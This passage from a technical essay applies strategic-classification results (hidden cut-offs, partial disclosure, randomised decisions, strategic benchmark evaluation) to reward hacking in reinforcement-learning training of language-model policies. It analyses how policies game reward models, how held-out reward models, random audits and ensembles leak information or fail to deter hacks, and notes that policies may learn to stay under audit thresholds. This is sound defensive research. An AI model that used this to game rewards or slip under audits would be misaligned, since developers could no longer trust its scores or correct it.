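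These results apply to a firm that wrongly assumes applicants know its rule. If the firm can predict what applicants will guess the rule to be, it can account for their response in training, and the usual learning guarantees hold again. Secrecy can also help the firm. In one simulation with two overlapping groups, it reduced the firm's errors regardless of how many examples applicants saw.

### Revealing part of the rule

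A designer can also narrow down the possible rules without revealing the exact one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that applicants share the same beliefs about which rule is in use. The designer announces a set of rules that must include the real one, and applicants then maximise their expected payoff over the rules in that set.

Suppose the school has fixed its cut-off at 76, and applicants think every value from 68 to 86 is equally likely. Coaching still costs 0.1 per point, and acceptance is still worth 2.

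| What the school reveals | Score people prepare for | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| The cut-off is 76 | 76 | Accepts unqualified people at 57 to 59 |
| Nothing | 86 | Rejects qualified people at 60 to 66 |
| The cut-off is between 68 and 79 | 79 | None |

Each extra point of coaching clears one more possible cut-off, and that added chance of passing is worth slightly more than the coaching costs, so people who prepare at all aim for the top of the range. The partial announcement sets the top of the range at a score that only qualified people can afford to reach. A school free to choose its cut-off would get the same accuracy by publishing a cut-off of 79, so partial disclosure is most useful when the rule is hard to change.

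The best announcement also depends on which mistakes matter. For rules with a single cut-off at or above the true requirement, Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections. Revealing nothing never produces more wrongful acceptances than full disclosure, but a partial announcement sometimes produces fewer than either. When people's beliefs about the rule can be arbitrary, finding the most accurate announcement is NP-hard.

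Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, assume much more cautious applicants, who prepare for the worst rule in the announced set $\Gamma$:

$$\max_{x'}\; \min_{f\in\Gamma}\; f(x') - c(x,x').$$

These applicants change their features only if they can satisfy every possible rule without too much effort. In one of the paper's examples, a firm will test either problem-solving or algorithms in a job interview, without saying which. Strong candidates already know both, while someone who knows only one has to learn the other to be safe.

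Hiding only a cut-off achieves little if applicants prepare for the highest cut-off they think possible. If the school's cut-off is 60 and it announces a range of 60 to 79, cautious applicants prepare for 79. The school accepts the same people it would have accepted had it published 79, and applicants who already score 60 to 78 pay for coaching they didn't need.

Announcing several possible rules that weigh the features differently can achieve more. In one simulation, the best published linear rule classified 88.4% of people correctly. Accuracy rose to 94.5% with a set of two possible rules and to 99.2% with three. The researchers built this population from three linear rules, so it suits the method unusually well. More ambiguity can also do harm by stopping qualified people from making the changes they need.

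### Secrecy when the rule keeps changing

*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a designer who updates the rule as applicants arrive one at a time. Applicants can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones. A rule loses a fraction $1-\gamma$ of its weight with each round, so a larger $\gamma$ means applicants remember old rules for longer.

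They compare the worst-case number of mistakes with the number when the designer reveals each rule. Secrecy can multiply it by up to about

$$\frac{k_{\mathrm{in}}}{1-\gamma},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $k_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the largest number of different starting points from which people can end up with the same features. A high $k_{\mathrm{in}}$ makes it hard for the designer to tell who an applicant originally was.

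The memory factor arises because applicants keep preparing for old rules after the designer changes them. In one construction by Shao and colleagues, the designer finds the right rule after a single mistake, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ this lag can cause another mistake in each of about ten rounds. Their analysis assumes that some rule would classify everyone correctly if people knew it, and that the designer's learning algorithm uses no randomness. They show that each factor is unavoidable in some cases, but ordinary cases may be much milder.

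A policy resembles these applicants in that its behaviour reflects rewards from many earlier updates. If a developer changes the reward model during training, the policy will keep some of the behaviour it learned from the old one for a while. In an extreme case, Wolf and colleagues found that policies that continued training from an overoptimised predecessor failed to recover under a better reward model.

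### When do random decisions improve accuracy?

Raising the cut-off fails when the cut-off needed is higher than the maximum score. If the true requirement in the exam were 90, the school would need a cut-off of 109 out of 100. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that random decisions can help in such cases.

Suppose half of all applicants are qualified and have a certificate. The other half are unqualified but can buy one for 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. If the designer accepts everyone with a certificate, all the unqualified applicants buy one. Accepting everybody or nobody is no better, so a fixed rule is right only 50% of the time.

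Now suppose the designer always accepts people with a certificate and accepts the others with 50% probability. Buying a certificate raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 50 percentage points, which is worth exactly what the certificate costs, so nobody gains by buying one. The designer is right about all the qualified people and half of the others, for an accuracy of 75%.

However, the designer has to keep its promise to randomise. Once nobody buys a certificate, the designer could reach 100% by rejecting everyone without one, and applicants who expect that will buy one. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, the designer has a reason to abandon any random rule that beats the best fixed rule.

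Noisy features avoid this problem. If the designer's check wrongly shows a certificate for half of the people who don't have one, a fixed rule of accepting everyone who appears to have one also reaches 75%. The designer can't go back on the arrangement because it doesn't know which results are wrong.

A reward model can create the same incentive without randomising, because it can give partial scores. It could give 1 with the certificate and 0.5 without. For a policy, this narrows the reward gap between two kinds of response, which weakens the incentive to game. It also weakens the incentive to improve, if the higher-scoring response really is better.

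### What can a developer hide from a policy?

A policy in training normally sees only the reward model's scores, not its weights, but a run like those of Wang, Du and colleagues provides about 307,000 scores. Applicants who can't see the classifier may get only one attempt and lose their place if they aim for 75 when the cut-off is 79. A policy that falls just short can try again at the next update. Hiding the reward model therefore doesn't protect the developer much, and it doesn't cause the kind of mistakes that Ghalme and colleagues describe.

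A developer can still hide a second measure, such as a held-out reward model that scores responses but never contributes to the training reward. Gao and colleagues used their gold model this way, and it showed that the true reward was falling. A developer could use a held-out model to decide when to stop training or which version of a policy to keep.

These decisions also leak information, though slowly. Choosing the best of 20 saved versions reveals at most $\log_2 20$, or about 4.3, bits about the held-out model, whereas reinforcement learning uses a score for every response. The larger risk is that the two reward models share an error, such as a preference for confident guesses. If so, the held-out score rises along with the training score and does not reveal the problem.

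The developer could also audit responses at random. Suppose a hack gains 1 point, and the developer checks 10% of responses and subtracts 5 points whenever it finds the hack. The average penalty is 0.5 points, so a policy that maximises its average reward still gains from the hack, even though it can't predict which responses the developer will check. To deter it, the developer would have to subtract more than 10 points or check more than 20% of responses.

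Random audits remove a fixed threshold that the policy could learn to stay under, as policies may have begun to do in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment.

### Rotating graders and ensembles

A developer with several reward models could pick one at random to score each response. The training objective averages over responses, and therefore over the choice of reward model, so ideal training leads to the same policy as using the models' average score every time. Picking at random therefore offers no more protection than an ensemble, which combines the models' scores. The cautious applicants in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model would respond differently, because they prepare for the strictest rule. A developer can make a policy behave more like them by using the lowest score in the ensemble.

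Suppose three reward models all give an honest answer 2 points. One trick gets scores of 5, 1 and 1, and another gets 4 from all three. Each trick has a reference probability of 1% against 99% for the honest answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Reward | Probability of the trick that fools one model | Probability of the trick that fools all three |
|---|---|---|
| The fooled model alone | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |
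| Average score, or a random grader | 22% | above 99.9% |
| Lowest score | almost 0% | above 99.9% |

Using the lowest score also has a drawback. If one reward model scores an unusual but excellent answer too low, the policy learns to avoid that answer, even if the other two score it highly.

The last column explains why ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't remove it in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023). The paper reported that ensemble members often make the same mistakes, and that ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

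The later results from Fu and colleagues and from Wolf and colleagues fit this pattern. Averaging several reward models worked far better than using a single unshaped reward but worse than shaping the reward, and in iterated training it helped only when the reward models were large. Ensembles of unrelated reward models may do better, since Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on one model mostly failed on others. However, their method couldn't find errors that two models shared.

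One result doesn't fit the argument about averages. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better answers late in training by removing random criteria from a rubric at each step. If the reward is an average of equally weighted criteria, random removal doesn't change its expected value, so ideal training would lead to the same policy. The gain presumably came from differences between real and ideal training. For example, a trick that satisfies many criteria at once may take longer to learn when the reward is noisier.

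### Random evaluation and its leaks

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies secrecy in a related setting, where a company develops a model to do well on someone else's benchmark. The evaluator wants the model to perform well on all tasks that matter to society but knows only some of them. The company may know others, for example from its private tests.

In this game, the evaluator first announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, then the company chooses its model, and then the evaluator draws the tasks. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the company trains for that list. If it draws one task at random from a hidden pool, the company does best by maximising its average performance over the tasks it thinks the pool might contain.

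A company that overestimates how much the evaluator knows will therefore work on tasks the evaluator has never heard of. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most proportional to the distance between the company's beliefs and the tasks' real importance. The benefit comes from the company's uncertainty about the pool, because a company that knew the pool would train for its average, as a policy does with rotating graders.

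One task gives a very noisy score, so an evaluator would rather use $k$ tasks. The variance of the score is then about $\sigma^2/k$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance between tasks. But if the company sees the tasks after each round, it has seen $kt$ of them after $t$ rounds. Starting from beliefs that match the tasks' real importance, the limit on society's loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{kt}{kt+N},$$

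where $N$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks and ten rounds, this fraction is 9% for $k=4$ and 44% for $k=32$. Using 32 tasks cuts the variance to an eighth but reveals the pool much faster.

The evaluator can counter the leak by finding and filling gaps in its pool. If it replaces a share $\rho$ of its task distribution each round, the paper's formula balances noise against leakage at roughly $k = \sigma\sqrt{\rho N}$ when $\rho N$ is large, so an evaluator that corrects faster can reveal more. Correction can be slow in practice. For example, the benchmark suite HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

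To test the theory, Truong and colleagues analysed the results of 48 AI systems on 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They summarised the questions as mixtures of eight skills. They simulated an evaluator that knew only 90 of 400 tasks, covering four skills, and a company with a fixed capacity to divide among the skills.

With random evaluation, a company that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best result for society. A published list kept it focused on the evaluator's four skills. Over 200 rounds without correction, the loss kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks. With correction, the loss rose and then fell. The experiment did not involve training a language model, so it tests the theory's predictions only for companies that behave as the model assumes.

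Such a company prepares for tasks it merely suspects are in the pool, whereas reinforcement learning changes a policy only through the rewards it receives. A criterion that never affects the reward therefore gives the policy no incentive to meet it, however uncertain the grading is. The leak would also be almost complete within one training run. If each of 307,000 scored responses revealed as much as one task from a pool of 400, the fraction above would be 99.9%.

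Truong and colleagues also assume that a higher score on a task is always a real improvement, so their model covers neglected tasks but not tricks that raise a score without improving the work. Their results apply more directly to the people who train the policy. A team that repeatedly adjusts $\beta$, the training data and the stopping point to do well on a held-out reward model is in much the same position as the company. Testing the policy on a fresh held-out model would show how much of the team's progress was real.
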